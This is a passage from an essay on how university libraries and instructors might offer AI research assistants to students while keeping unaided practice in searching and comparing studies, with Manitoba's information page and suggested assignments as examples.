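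The main reason to have students do some work without an assistant is the earlier argument that novices may never learn to do what it does for them. The companies' figures, even if accurate, do not address that concern, because a student who opens more articles with an assistant may still be unable to find or compare them without one.

Libraries can offer an AI assistant without setting one policy for everyone. At Manitoba, the link to the assistant first leads to a page about its purpose and limits. The provost's office also asked the library to make clear that the tool was available but not endorsed over other methods, and that individual instructors might have their own rules. This takes little effort, though students may click past the page without reading it.

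Assignments are more likely to make a difference. In a course that teaches research skills, students could search a database and compare two studies before they try the assistant, then explain what each method missed. In a later course, they could use the assistant to find articles but discuss them in class without notes. Nobody has yet tested how much unaided practice beginners need, and the amount probably differs between historians who will spend years in archives and engineers who need a few good papers.
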